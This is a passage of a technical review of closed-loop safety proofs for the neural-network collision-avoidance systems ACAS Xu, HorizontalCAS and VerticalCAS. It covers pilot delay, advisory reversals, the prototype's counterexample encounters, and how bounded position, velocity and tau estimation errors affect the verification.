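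A margin of 5 ft/s² is fairly generous for the ownship. The proof allows a pilot who receives the "descend" advisory to accelerate downwards at 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², which includes the whole range that Julian and Kochenderfer assumed when they built the table. The main exception is "clear of conflict", where the proof allows up to 8 ft/s² in either direction and the table's model allows up to 10.7.

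The table's model lets the intruder accelerate at up to an eighth of gravity, but in this proof the intruder always flies level, and the networks have no input for its vertical rate.

A proof usually needs tighter limits than the model used to build the table, because the proof fails if an NMAC is possible at all, whereas the table can leave a very small chance of one. Katz and colleagues (2021) replace the yes/no answer with an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC.

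### Unsafe advisories outside the reachable set

A later check of VerticalCAS networks did find unsafe advisories. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) started from a safe envelope, a set of rules for which advisories are safe in each state. An earlier team that included Mitsch and Platzer had already proved that an aircraft following these rules avoids an NMAC for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues therefore only had to check whether any of the networks' advisories broke the rules, without following the aircraft second by second.

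They tested networks with six layers of 45 neurons against intruders in level flight, leaving out "clear of conflict" advisories. The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and the other six failed. In one example, the ownship already has an advisory to climb, the network reverses it to a descent, and an NMAC follows six seconds later.

These failures do not refute the earlier proof, which concerned smaller networks. The scope also differs, because Teuber and colleagues check every state in the envelope, including states that the system might never reach. Julian's thesis, *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks* (2020), explains that a network can give an unsafe advisory in some state and still be safe in operation if its earlier advisories keep the aircraft out of that state. The cell-based algorithm accounts for this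 because it follows only the cells that it has reached.

For the same reason, the VerticalCAS proof's guarantee depends on where encounters begin. Suppose a sensor first detects an intruder 300 ft above the ownship, ten seconds before horizontal separation is lost. The proof may not cover this encounter, because the system had no chance to act earlier.

### Pilot delay and repeated reversals

The proof also assumes that the pilot responds at once. To test this assumption, Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any of the advisories from the last three seconds. The algorithm records the recent advisories that led to each cell and moves the cell under each of them. The reachable set then contains many NMACs, even with δ back at zero.

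These NMACs come from a cycle of reversals. Suppose the ownship is slightly below the intruder and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The ownship rises past the intruder. Continuing to climb is now better, so the system reverses its advisory just as the pilot begins to act on the outdated instruction to descend. The ownship sinks back, and the cycle can repeat until the aircraft lose horizontal separation at nearly the same altitude.

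In the model, the pilot can choose again each second among the recent advisories, so the proof has to cover the worst sequence of choices, even though few pilots would be wrong so consistently.

Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee with a rule outside the network. After one reversal, the system keeps its previous advisory whenever the network would reverse again. With this rule, the algorithm finds no reachable NMAC for a three-second delay.

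The rule is stricter than Asmar and Kochenderfer's vertical logic, which applies a finite online penalty to early reversals that a large enough difference in scores can outweigh. An absolute limit could also do harm in encounters that this proof doesn't cover. If the intruder started to climb or descend after the first reversal, a second reversal might be the only way to avoid a collision.

### The HorizontalCAS proof

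Turns are harder to analyse than climbs, because each turn of the ownship rotates the frame in which the system measures the intruder's position. The bounds on the next state were too loose with range and bearing as inputs, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained networks that take the intruder's position as two distances, one ahead of the ownship and one to the side.

The grid has 74.1 million cells, with headings in steps of one degree. Checking five advisories in each of 40 networks for every cell takes 14.8 billion queries, which ReluVal completed in 227 CPU-hours. The calculation starts with every cell at a tau of 80 seconds, and at each step it adds the cells at the edge of the sensing region, in case another aircraft appears there.

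As tau falls, an empty area opens up around the ownship. The set stops changing 115 seconds after tau reaches zero. At the fixed speeds of 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder, the proof guarantees that the aircraft are at least 1,046 ft apart, more than twice the NMAC distance, once they have lost vertical separation.

The margin is fragile, however. With δ at zero, the intruder flies perfectly straight, and so does the ownship under "clear of conflict". The ownship makes weak turns at exactly 1.5 degrees a second and strong turns at exactly 3.5, although the strong-turn range used to build the table is centered on 3. Increasing δ slightly widens the range of turn rates for both aircraft, and the reachable set then includes an NMAC.

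Julian and Kochenderfer slightly relaxed the limit on the intruder's turn rate by lowering the penalty for alerts in the reward function and training new networks on the resulting table, which recommends turns over a larger area. These networks alert more often, but the proof now holds for a δ of 0.2 degrees a second. That is still very restrictive, because an intruder limited to 0.2 degrees a second needs seven and a half minutes to turn through 90 degrees, and the model behind the table lets it turn five times as fast.

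The proof also fails in initial tests with equal speeds. An intruder directly behind the ownship at 185 ft/s falls back by 15 ft every second, which leaves some room for rounding errors. At equal speeds it does not fall back, so any error that brings it closer can accumulate. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute the failure to such errors.

They also describe a limit that finer cells would not remove. If the intruder is at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the ownship, it can chase the ownship into an NMAC. A real intruder is unlikely to do this, but a proof that covers every possible movement must include it. The 45 prototype networks accept intruder speeds well above the ownship's. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, by Bak and Tran, reports unsafe encounters even with perfect sensors.

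Julian and Kochenderfer also tested how late HorizontalCAS can begin to act, which matters if the ownship has to ignore one intruder for a while to avoid another. They excluded intruder starting positions inside a circle around the ownship. When the circle extended 2,000 ft behind the ownship and 10,000 ft ahead, an intruder that started outside it could still reach an NMAC. When they extended it to 11,600 ft ahead, the system was provably safe. For an intruder straight ahead, this is a minimum detection distance of about 1.9 nautical miles at the speeds and turn rates assumed in the proof.

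### Where perfect sensing enters

None of the four steps mentions a sensor. The assumption of perfect sensing lies in the use of the same cell for two purposes. The verifier lists the advisories that are possible in a cell, and the algorithm then moves that same cell forward under those advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer write the region that the aircraft can reach from a cell S as:

R(S) = { g(s, a) : s ∈ S, a ∈ A(S) }

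Here g gives the state one second later, and A(S) lists the advisories that the network can give when its input lies in the cell S. Since g is applied to the true state s, the formula is correct only if the network's input lies in the same cell as s.

Suppose the intruder in the vertical example is actually 218 ft above the ownship, in the cell from 200 to 220 ft, where "descend" is the only possible advisory. If the tracker estimates 224 ft, the network's input comes from the next cell, where it might choose "clear of conflict", and the ownship would carry on as before. The algorithm never computed where states in the 200 to 220 ft cell lead under that advisory, so the proof does not cover what happens next.

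The proof still holds if an error stays within one cell, because the algorithm already allows every listed advisory at every point in the cell. But this is not a dependable safety margin, because near the edge of a cell even a tiny error can put the input in the next one. Smaller cells make the proof more precise but leave less room for sensor error.

The proof also assumes that tau is known exactly and falls by one every second. A real system has to estimate tau, and if the estimate jumps, HorizontalCAS may run a different network from the one in the proof.

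To allow for errors in the state estimate, the verifier has to search a region larger than the cell that the algorithm moves forward. Julian and Kochenderfer tried this on HorizontalCAS.

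## Are the ACAS Xu prototype networks safe even with perfect sensors?

The prototype networks are not safe over the full range of speeds they accept. The HorizontalCAS proof holds at one pair of speeds, but the 45 prototype networks take both speeds as inputs. Bak and Tran found encounters in which, with exact measurements, these networks let the ownship fly into an NMAC or even steer it into one. Other teams have proved the prototype safe from particular sets of starting positions, but those proofs cover only a small part of the range.

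### Ten encounters proved safe

*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) analyses ten encounters in which both aircraft are at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks run. In each, the intruder flies straight, both speeds stay constant and each aircraft starts on one exact heading. Only the ownship's starting position varies, by up to 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forwards or backwards. In eight of the ten encounters, the aircraft would meet after about 100 seconds if neither turned. One of the ten is head-on. In the others, both aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because the rules normally put opposing traffic at different altitudes.

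The team described the possible states with star sets. A star set has a centre c, direction vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear limits on how far it extends along them:

Θ = { c + Σ αᵢvᵢ : Cα ≤ d }

Each number αᵢ scales one of the vectors, and the matrix C and the vector d limit the values the αᵢ can take. Unlike a box, a star set can be slanted. If all the possible positions lie along a diagonal strip, a star set can follow the strip, whereas a box around it would include corners that no aircraft could reach.

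At each step, the tool passes the set through the network and lists the possible advisories. If there are two, it continues with two sets. It has to keep each set paired with its own advisory, or the number of combinations grows far faster. In the team's example, with two possible advisories per set, ten steps produce 512 sets if the pairs stay together and 781,250 if the tool combines every set with every advisory.

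Two tools, NNV and nnenum, each found all ten encounters safe. NNV took about 39 hours per encounter on average and nnenum took 172 seconds. nnenum was about 820 times as fast partly because it replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation obtained from simulations, so its calculation is less strict than NNV's.

The model runs the networks every two seconds, but ACAS Xu chooses an advisory every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also say that ten encounters do not cover the state space.

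### An intruder that appears at 8,000 ft

Clavière and colleagues covered every direction of approach, but only with the ownship flying at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. The intruder starts on a circle with a radius of 8,000 ft around the ownship, at the same altitude, and flies straight into the circle. The team divided these starts into 198,764 boxes, each covering 80 ft of the circle and 0.01 radians of heading.

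For each box, the program alternates between two calculations. ReluVal bounds the network's scores to find the possible advisories, and a second tool bounds the motion of the aircraft at every instant until the next network run. The HorizontalCAS proof checks only whole seconds, which Clavière and colleagues criticise as not fully sound. This makes little practical difference in that proof, because the aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s and so cannot use up a margin of more than 500 ft between two checks.

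The program follows each encounter for up to 20 seconds. If it cannot prove a box safe, it splits the box into eight and tries again, at most twice. After about 12 days, it had proved 90.3% of the starts safe. The rest are undecided, and are most common when the intruder approaches from ahead and to one side, where the proved share falls to about 75%.

Some of the undecided starts must lead to real NMACs. An intruder that appears dead ahead and flies straight at the ownship closes at 1,300 ft/s, so the two meet in about six seconds. In this model, an advisory takes effect one second after the measurement it is based on. Even if the first advisory is a strong turn, the aircraft pass only about 485 ft apart, which is still an NMAC. No network could make that start safe by turning at 3 degrees a second, so it was impossible to prove every start safe.

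Manzanas Lopez and colleagues contrast the 75% with their own full proofs for intruders that approach from the side. Star sets are probably more precise than the boxes that Clavière and colleagues used, but the comparison is uneven because the ten encounters begin much further apart and leave the ownship far more time to turn.

### An uncertain start is not a sensor error

Both studies allow for uncertainty about where an encounter begins. This is easy to mistake for sensor error. If a(s) is the advisory that the network gives in state s, and g gives the state at the next step, the loop without sensor error or delay is:

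sₖ₊₁ = g(sₖ, a(sₖ)) for every s₀ in the starting set

With a sensor error eₖ, which can change at every step, it becomes:

sₖ₊₁ = g(sₖ, a(sₖ + eₖ))

In the first equation, the analyst does not know where the ownship starts, but the network always receives the true state.

In one of the ten encounters, a faster intruder approaches from directly behind. The ownship turns right if it starts to the right of the intruder's path and left if it starts to the left, and the proof covers both cases. But if the ownship is 100 ft to the right and its sensors place it 100 ft to the left, it may turn left, across the intruder's path. The proof doesn't cover this combination. A larger starting set would not add it, because every extra position would still be paired with the advisory for that exact position.

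Near such a boundary, a tiny discrepancy can change the manoeuvre. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues simulated 1,000 random starts of each encounter in both tools. In seven encounters, the ownship's paths in the two tools agreed to within a millionth of a foot. In the encounter with the intruder behind, they differed sideways by 243 ft on average and as much as 1,100 ft, because the advisory differed between the tools at one step. The team suspects small differences in how the tools compute the motion. Both tools still found the encounter safe, so a different advisory does not always lead to an NMAC.

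### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove the prototype safe at every speed and heading in its range. They assume, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors are perfect. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, just beyond the range in which the networks operate.

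Their method, quantised backreachability, slightly changes the controller so that it rounds the state to a grid before the network runs. On a 500 ft grid, the network receives 5,250 ft for any intruder between 5,000 and 5,500 ft east of the ownship. The controller also rounds the ownship's heading and both speeds. Rounding adds a small, bounded error to the network's input, but the aircraft still move continuously. A single run of the network then gives the advisory for a whole grid box, so the method needs no network verifier.

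The search then works backwards from the NMACs:

1. Divide all NMAC states into boxes. Only relative positions and headings matter, so the intruder can always sit at the origin and fly east. A grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees gives 1,267,200 boxes, counting separately each previous advisory and whether the aircraft share an altitude or are converging vertically.
2. Take one box and the advisory that led into it, and move both aircraft back by one second. At a known turn rate, the motion is linear and reversible, so this step adds no rounding.
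3. Run the networks on every grid state that the earlier region touches. Keep only the parts where a network really gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the parts that remain. If every branch dies out, no encounter can reach that NMAC box. If a branch extends beyond 60,760 ft, it is a path from a valid start to an NMAC.
5. Replay a start from that path with the original networks, without rounding. If the replay also ends in an NMAC, the failure is real. Otherwise, halve one of the grid sizes and search again.

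The HorizontalCAS method has no such replay to separate real NMACs from the effects of rounding. Bak and Tran prove that their refinement must end with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real NMAC in the original. A proof for the rounded system does not guarantee that the original is safe, but they suggest that the rounded system could itself be attractive for certification because it behaves like a large lookup table.

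### The encounters that end in an NMAC

The first search, on the coarse grid, usually found a real NMAC in less than a minute. Bak and Tran publish four examples from their searches. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives what the separation would have been if neither aircraft had turned, calculated from the starting states by straight-line geometry.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Separation at the NMAC (ft) | Separation without any turn (ft) |
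|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast intruder from ahead and to the left | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | about 490 |
| Fast intruder from behind and to the left | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | about 4,300 |
| Two fast aircraft, 75 seconds before they reach the same altitude | 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 | about 56,000 |
| Slower intruder from ahead and to the right | 111 | 390 | under 500 | about 70 |

In the first encounter, the network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the NMAC follows 56 seconds later. A strong left turn at the same moment, held for 30 seconds, would have kept the ownship more than 4,000 ft from the intruder's path. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, because the ownship is so slow, but the main problem seems to be that the network advised a turn in the wrong direction while there was still enough time to avoid the intruder.

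Bak and Tran call the second encounter particularly concerning. The intruder would have crossed well behind the ownship, but the network starts turning the ownship right when the aircraft are about 54,500 ft apart and continues until the ownship is back in the intruder's path. A system can reduce total NMACs in simulation and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

The third encounter, found by refining the grid, is similar, although the margin is only 1.5 ft. Without any turn, the aircraft would have passed each other horizontally about 36 seconds before they reached the same altitude. Instead, a long right turn brings the ownship onto nearly the same heading as the intruder, and the two are still close when vertical separation is lost.

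In the fourth case, the aircraft really are on a collision course, and the network has more than two and a half minutes to resolve it. About 17 seconds before the end, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. The speeds are about 66 and 231 knots, so the failures are not confined to extremely fast intruders.

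### Where the prototype does pass

Most of the failures that Bak and Tran found had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so they next tried a fast ownship. They proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and any intruder speed in the networks' range. The proof used a grid of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, covered 3.7 million boxes and took about 32 minutes. It fails for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, a range that includes the third encounter in the table. The safe range begins at about 590 knots, faster than airliners usually cruise, so the result is of little use for most unmanned aircraft.

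This proof also checks for NMACs only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,000 ft/s each would cross the 1,000-ft-wide NMAC circle in half a second, so an NMAC could begin and end between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. Their counterexamples are still valid because the NMACs in them occur at the times checked.

The rounded prototype also passed at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s. That proof took 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two processor-hours, compared with 227 CPU-hours for the smaller HorizontalCAS networks. The prototype is therefore safe at some speeds, but Bak and Tran could not find a simple limit on the intruder's speed that would make it safe. When they searched only among slow intruders, they still found failures such as the fourth encounter.

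### How often random encounters fail

Random simulation finds some of these failures but rarely finds the unusual ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at a single altitude and found about 17 NMACs per 1.5 million encounters. The mean speeds in the failed runs were 133 ft/s for the ownship and 998 ft/s for the intruder. (One sentence in the paper reverses the slow and fast aircraft.) No failed run had an intruder slower than 928 ft/s, although the backward search found a failure with an intruder at 390 ft/s. Another 150 million runs, in which the aircraft were also converging vertically, produced only about 0.07 NMACs per 1.5 million.

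Sheikhi and Bak turned the closed loop into a benchmark of eight cases, T1 to T8, and ran a million simulations of each. The column headings give the results as percentages, but the captions call them collisions per million. They must be percentages, because a million runs cannot produce 0.2333 collisions. Read this way, the result of 0.0008 for T8, where everything varies, is 8 NMACs per million, close to the 11 per million that Bak and Tran's rate implies.

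Converted to NMACs per million runs, with both aircraft at the same altitude, four of the cases look like this:

| Case | What varies | Intruder flies straight | Intruder holds a constant turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | intruder's starting position | 2,333 | 0 to 10,607 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 | 1,924 to 9,920 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 2,258 | 4,785 to 21,898 |
| T8 | all of these | 8 | 411 to 599 |

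The range in the last column covers weak and strong turns in both directions. In T8, an intruder that keeps turning causes 50 to 75 times as many NMACs as one that flies straight. This matters because all the proofs of the prototype described above assume that the intruder flies straight.

These rates do not measure the risk in real traffic. T1 to T3 hold the other variables at values where NMACs are fairly common, such as an ownship at 111 ft/s and an intruder at 1,019 ft/s in T1. T8 has the opposite bias, because most pairs of aircraft that start ten nautical miles apart on random headings never come close.

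All eight benchmark cases produced at least a few NMACs at a single altitude, so no tool could prove any of them safe as stated. That includes T8, which Sheikhi and Bak thought in 2023 was beyond the available tools to verify fully. With vertical convergence, T8 produced no NMACs in a million runs, but it is still unsafe because its range includes every starting state in T4, a narrower case that produced three. These simulations all use perfect measurements, though the benchmark also proposes variants with position noise.

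### What this means for ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the early tables from which they were compressed, so it is unclear from their counterexamples whether the fault comes from the tables or from compressing them into networks. The jump in bearing seems to come from the networks' input format, but a long turn towards the intruder might already be in the tables. Running the four encounters on the original tables would help settle this.

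Even a fault in the early table would not show that the standardised system is unsafe. Its different tables, vertical advisories, averaging and online costs could each prevent the NMACs in the four encounters, or cause others. The standardised system can be tested on the counterexamples.

No newer closed-loop analysis of the prototype appears to have replaced Bak and Tran's, and recent work on these networks has mostly addressed other questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the ten single-output properties from *Reluplex*, in 186 combinations of property and network. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a network violates one of these properties. Neither follows the aircraft over time.

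In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) correct compression errors by pairing each network with a small table of the inputs it gets wrong. The combination matches the original table at every grid point, so it also reproduces any unsafe advisory in that table. They built the method for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, and estimate that the full state spaces of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu are up to four orders of magnitude larger.

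The prototype has no general safety proof that could be extended to cover sensor error. Every NMAC that Bak and Tran found with perfect sensors remains reachable when sensor error is allowed, because the allowed errors include zero. A proof that tolerates sensor error has to start from a narrower claim that already holds with perfect sensors, such as the one proved for HorizontalCAS at fixed speeds.

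## What happens to the proof when position and velocity estimates are wrong by a bounded amount?

The HorizontalCAS proof fails when the intruder's estimated position may be wrong by up to 5% of its distance. Julian and Kochenderfer could not rule out an NMAC in this case because the network could keep switching between strong left and strong right turns. The failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe. The test also covered only position errors, since the network still received the exact relative heading and tau, and both speeds were fixed.

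### Enlarging the cell for the network only

The error-free algorithm uses each cell twice, first to list the advisories the network can give and then to move the aircraft forward. To allow for sensor error, Julian and Kochenderfer enlarge the cell for the first use only. If E is the set of possible errors, the network's input can be anywhere in the enlarged cell:

c ⊕ E = { s + e : s ∈ c, e ∈ E }

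The region that the aircraft can reach from cell c in one second is then:

R(c) = { g(s, a) : s ∈ c, a ∈ A(c ⊕ E) }

As before, g gives the state one second later and A lists the possible advisories. The true state s still comes from the original cell c.

In the vertical encounter from the error-free proof, the intruder is 200 to 220 ft above the ownship and the only possible advisory is "descend". If the altitude estimate may be wrong by up to 10 ft, the verifier has to search from 190 to 230 ft. If it finds "clear of conflict" at 224 ft, the algorithm moves the original cell forward under both advisories, and the smallest possible relative altitude after one second falls from 203.6 to 196 ft.

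The algorithm should move the original cell forward, not the enlarged one, because a wrong estimate can change the advisory but does not itself move either aircraft. Moving the enlarged cell would add 10 ft of imaginary movement in each direction every second, or 100 ft after ten seconds. The unsafe cells also stay unchanged, because an NMAC depends on the aircraft's actual positions.

### Which errors this covers

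The method covers every pattern of errors within the bound. Suppose the true state is in a cell that the algorithm has reached. The estimate then lies in the enlarged cell, so the network's advisory is on the list, and the algorithm moves the original cell forward under that advisory. The true state one second later is therefore in the next set, and the same argument applies at each later step.

This argument does not depend on how the error at one moment relates to the error at the next. The error can be random, drift slowly or stay the same for the whole encounter. This is an advantage because bearing errors, for example, tend to persist from one measurement to the next, and a proof that assumed independent errors would not cover them.

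The disadvantage is that the method also covers errors that no working tracker would produce. At a distance of 10,000 ft, a 5% error allows the intruder to appear 500 ft to the right of its true position and, one second later, 500 ft to the left. The intruder would seem to have moved 1,000 ft sideways in one second, which is more than five times its actual speed in HorizontalCAS. A change of tracking source might cause one such jump, but the proof has to allow for one every second.

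An analyst could exclude these jumps by including the current error in the state and limiting how much the error can change per second. The algorithm already handles pilot delay in a similar way, by recording recent advisories. But adding the error would take much more computation. If each of the two position errors had ten possible intervals, the HorizontalCAS grid would grow from 74.1 million cells to 7.4 billion.

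### The 5% experiment

Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each HorizontalCAS cell by 5% of the distance to its centre, both along the ownship's heading and to the side. The allowed error in each direction is therefore 2,500 ft at 50,000 ft, the edge of the system's range, but only 100 ft at 2,000 ft. For an intruder straight ahead, the sideways error is about 3 degrees of bearing.

With estimation error included, ReluVal took about 100 times as long to list the possible advisories. The error-free analysis took 227 CPU-hours, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to about 23,000 CPU-hours, or more than two and a half years on a single processor. The error expands a cell 100 ft square at a distance of 10,000 ft to 1,100 ft square, 121 times the area, so ReluVal has to split it more often.

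The analysis did not prove the system safe. In many cells, the network could advise either "strong left" or "strong right", whatever the previous advisory had been. The penalty for reversals should bias the networks towards continuing a turn, but an error of 5% was enough to overcome that bias.

An example shows the danger. Suppose both aircraft are at the same altitude, 7,700 ft apart and flying straight at each other at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s. They will meet in 20 seconds if neither turns. In the proof's model, a strong turn is 3.5 degrees a second, so if the ownship holds a strong left turn for all 20 seconds, it turns 70 degrees and the aircraft stay at least about 2,300 ft apart.

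Now suppose errors make the advisory alternate every second. The ownship turns 3.5 degrees left, then 3.5 degrees back to its original heading. Each pair of turns moves it about 12 ft to the left. After 20 seconds it has moved only 122 ft sideways, well inside the 500 ft NMAC distance, even though it has been turning as hard as the system allows the whole time. If the turns come in the order left, right, right, left, even this sideways drift cancels out.

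### What the failed proof leaves open

The experiment does not show that such a sequence can occur, because the algorithm overestimates what can happen and a real trajectory might not stay in the places where both turns are possible. Julian and Kochenderfer do not report a simulated encounter in which errors of up to 5% cause an NMAC.

The paper also reports results for only one size of error. A proof for 5% would cover every smaller error, but a failure at 5% does not rule out a proof at 1%. Even without sensor error, the original HorizontalCAS proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly, so it had little room for further uncertainty. The paper does not state whether the experiment used the original networks or the more cautious ones that tolerated a wider range of turn rates.

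The method proved VerticalCAS safe with pilot delay, but the sensor-error experiment ended without a proof. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists both as uncertainties that the method can incorporate and that can be "proven safe". The abstract accurately claims only that the method can incorporate sensor error.

A constant position error is much less dangerous than an alternating one. Suppose the tracker always places the intruder b feet from its true position, in the same compass direction, and makes no other errors. The reported positions then follow a path that a real aircraft could fly, so the error-free proof applies to them. Once vertical separation is lost, the ownship stays at least 1,046 ft from the reported position, and therefore at least 1,046 − b ft from the real intruder. Under the assumptions of that proof, a constant error of up to 546 ft cannot cause an NMAC.

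This argument fails when the error changes during the encounter, because the phantom then no longer moves like an aircraft in the proof. So it matters how quickly an error has to change to cause a failure. *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, Julian's thesis, describes a method that searches for the most likely sequence of input disturbances that makes a network controller fail, so that engineers can judge whether the sequence is realistic. Julian designed it for networks with large inputs, such as images, for which reachability analysis takes too much computation. For HorizontalCAS, this kind of search might show whether a slow drift is enough to cause an NMAC.

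### Proposed remedies

Julian and Kochenderfer write that a higher penalty for reversals, or online costs that prevent repeated ones, can fix the problem. They do not report testing either remedy with sensor error. They did test a rule against repeated reversals, but that test used VerticalCAS with pilot delay and exact measurements.

A higher penalty would make the network less likely to reverse a turn. Left and right turns are equally good along some line of intruder positions. With a strong enough penalty, the network would reverse its advised turn only if the intruder appeared at least h feet past this line, on the side where the opposite turn is better. If the intruder is really on the line, only errors of at least h feet can make the advisory alternate. To prevent this at 10,000 ft with a 5% error, h would have to be more than 500 ft. However, the system would also be slower to correct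 a turn that really was in the wrong direction.

Limiting reversals would stop the endless alternation, but it could also force the ownship to keep following a wrong advisory. Suppose the ownship correctly starts to turn left and an error then causes a reversal to the right. If the rule allows only one reversal, the ownship has to keep turning right even after the estimate improves. Neither remedy directly addresses an error that makes a dangerous intruder look harmless and causes the network to advise "clear of conflict" too early. Only rerunning the analysis would show whether the benefits outweigh these problems.

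### How a velocity error reaches the network

A wrong velocity estimate can affect three of the prototype networks' five inputs (both speeds and the relative heading) and tau, which selects the network.

The tracker estimates the intruder's velocity as two horizontal components, v_x and v_y. The system converts them into a speed and a relative heading:

v_int = √(v_x² + v_y²)

ψ = direction of (v_x, v_y) − ownship's heading

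Suppose the estimated velocity may differ from the true velocity by up to ε in any horizontal direction. The speed can then be wrong by up to ε. The largest possible heading error is arcsin(ε / v_int), as long as ε is smaller than the true speed. A sideways error therefore matters much more for a slow intruder, as these figures for an error of 20 ft/s show:

| True intruder speed (ft/s) | Range of estimated speeds (ft/s) | Largest heading error (degrees) |
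|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 to 80 | 19.5 |
| 185 | 165 to 205 | 6.2 |
| 600 | 580 to 620 | 1.9 |
| 1,100 | 1,080 to 1,120 | 1.0 |

If the intruder flies at less than 20 ft/s, the estimated heading could point in any direction. At the HorizontalCAS intruder speed of 185 ft/s, the heading could be wrong by about 6 degrees either way. The cells in the proof are only one degree wide, so the verifier would have to search a range of about 13 degrees for each cell.

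An error in the ownship's heading shifts two inputs by the same amount, because the system subtracts this heading to calculate both the intruder's bearing and its relative heading. At a range of 10,000 ft, a 2-degree error in bearing is equivalent to a sideways error of about 350 ft in the intruder's position. A radar that measures bearing relative to the ownship's nose would avoid the error in bearing, but not the error in relative heading.

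Vertical velocity has a different effect. The horizontal networks do not take it as an input, but the system needs it to estimate tau. If both vertical rates stay constant, h is the relative altitude in feet and r is the rate at which the aircraft are closing vertically, then:

τ = (|h| − 100) / r

Suppose an intruder is 1,100 ft above the ownship and closing at 20 ft/s. Tau is 50 seconds. If the closing rate could be wrong by up to 5 ft/s, tau could be anywhere from 40 to 67 seconds. HorizontalCAS has networks for tau values of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds and rounds tau down to the nearest of these, so it could use either the 40-second or the 60-second network.

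The same error matters far more when the aircraft are closing slowly. An intruder 300 ft above and closing at 4 ft/s also has a tau of 50 seconds, but the estimated closing rate could be anything from 9 ft/s to −1 ft/s, where a negative rate means the aircraft are moving apart. The estimated tau could be as low as 22 seconds, or the estimate could imply that the aircraft will never lose vertical separation. For finite values of tau, any of four networks could run.

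Altitude errors also affect tau. When the aircraft are closing at 4 ft/s, an altitude error of 100 ft changes tau by 25 seconds.

A proof that allows for these errors has to combine the advisories of every network that could run. If p is the previous advisory, which the system knows exactly, and T(τ) contains all the values of tau that the system might estimate, the list becomes:

A(c, τ, p) = all advisories that network N(p, τ′) can give on c ⊕ E, for any τ′ in T(τ)

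Here E must include errors in speed and heading as well as position. When the algorithm moves the aircraft forward, it still counts down the true tau, for the same reason that it moves the original cell.

HorizontalCAS networks have no speed inputs, so a wrong speed estimate cannot change their advice directly, though a wrong heading or tau can. For the prototype networks, the grid would need both speeds as extra dimensions. Bak and Tran divided the speed ranges into 11 and 12 steps in their first, coarse search. The same division would multiply the 74.1 million HorizontalCAS cells by 132, to almost 10 billion, before allowing for sensor error.

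### Rounding as a bounded error

Bak and Tran's proof for a fast ownship includes a bounded velocity error, although the error comes from rounding and not from a sensor. The proof's grid divides position into 250 ft intervals, and the network receives the midpoint of each interval, so the position error is at most 125 ft along each axis. The speed error is at most 50 ft/s, and the heading error is at most 1.5 degrees.

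Of the closed-loop studies of these networks discussed above, only this one puts a bounded error on the speeds the network receives. Julian and Kochenderfer included uncertainty in how quickly the aircraft could turn or change their vertical rate, but the network still received the exact resulting state. The star-set and 8,000 ft studies also gave the networks the true speeds.

Rounding is much easier to handle than sensor error because it always gives the same result for the same state. If an intruder is 5,010 ft east of the ownship, a controller with a 250 ft grid always rounds the distance to 5,125 ft. A sensor with an error of up to 125 ft could report anything from 4,885 to 5,135 ft. The controller would round that reading to either 4,875 or 5,125 ft, and the network might give a different advisory for each. For an intruder at 5,010 ft, Bak and Tran's proof covers only the 5,125 ft input.

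The speed error also stays the same for the whole encounter, because both aircraft fly at constant speed and the controller rounds each speed to the same value every time. The proof therefore does not cover a speed estimate that fluctuates.

Bak and Tran did not extend the backward search to sensor error, but it could be done. At each step, the search would have to keep every state from which some estimate within the bound leads to the required advisory, instead of checking only the grid box that contains the true state. If the estimate could fall one box to either side in all five rounded quantities, the search would have to consider 3⁵ = 243 boxes for each true one. That might be manageable because networks this small run quickly, but the search would rule out fewer branches.

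### Local robustness in networks for small drones

Another approach asks where an error would leave the advisory unchanged. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, studied networks trained on an early table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every input within a distance δ of x. (This δ is unrelated to the margin on turn rates in the closed-loop proofs.)

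Local robustness helps a closed-loop proof. If the enlarged cell c ⊕ E lies entirely in a region with a single advisory, the sensor error cannot change what the ownship does there. The inputs include both speeds and the relative heading, so a robust region also covers some velocity error. It does not cover an error in tau that causes a different network to run.

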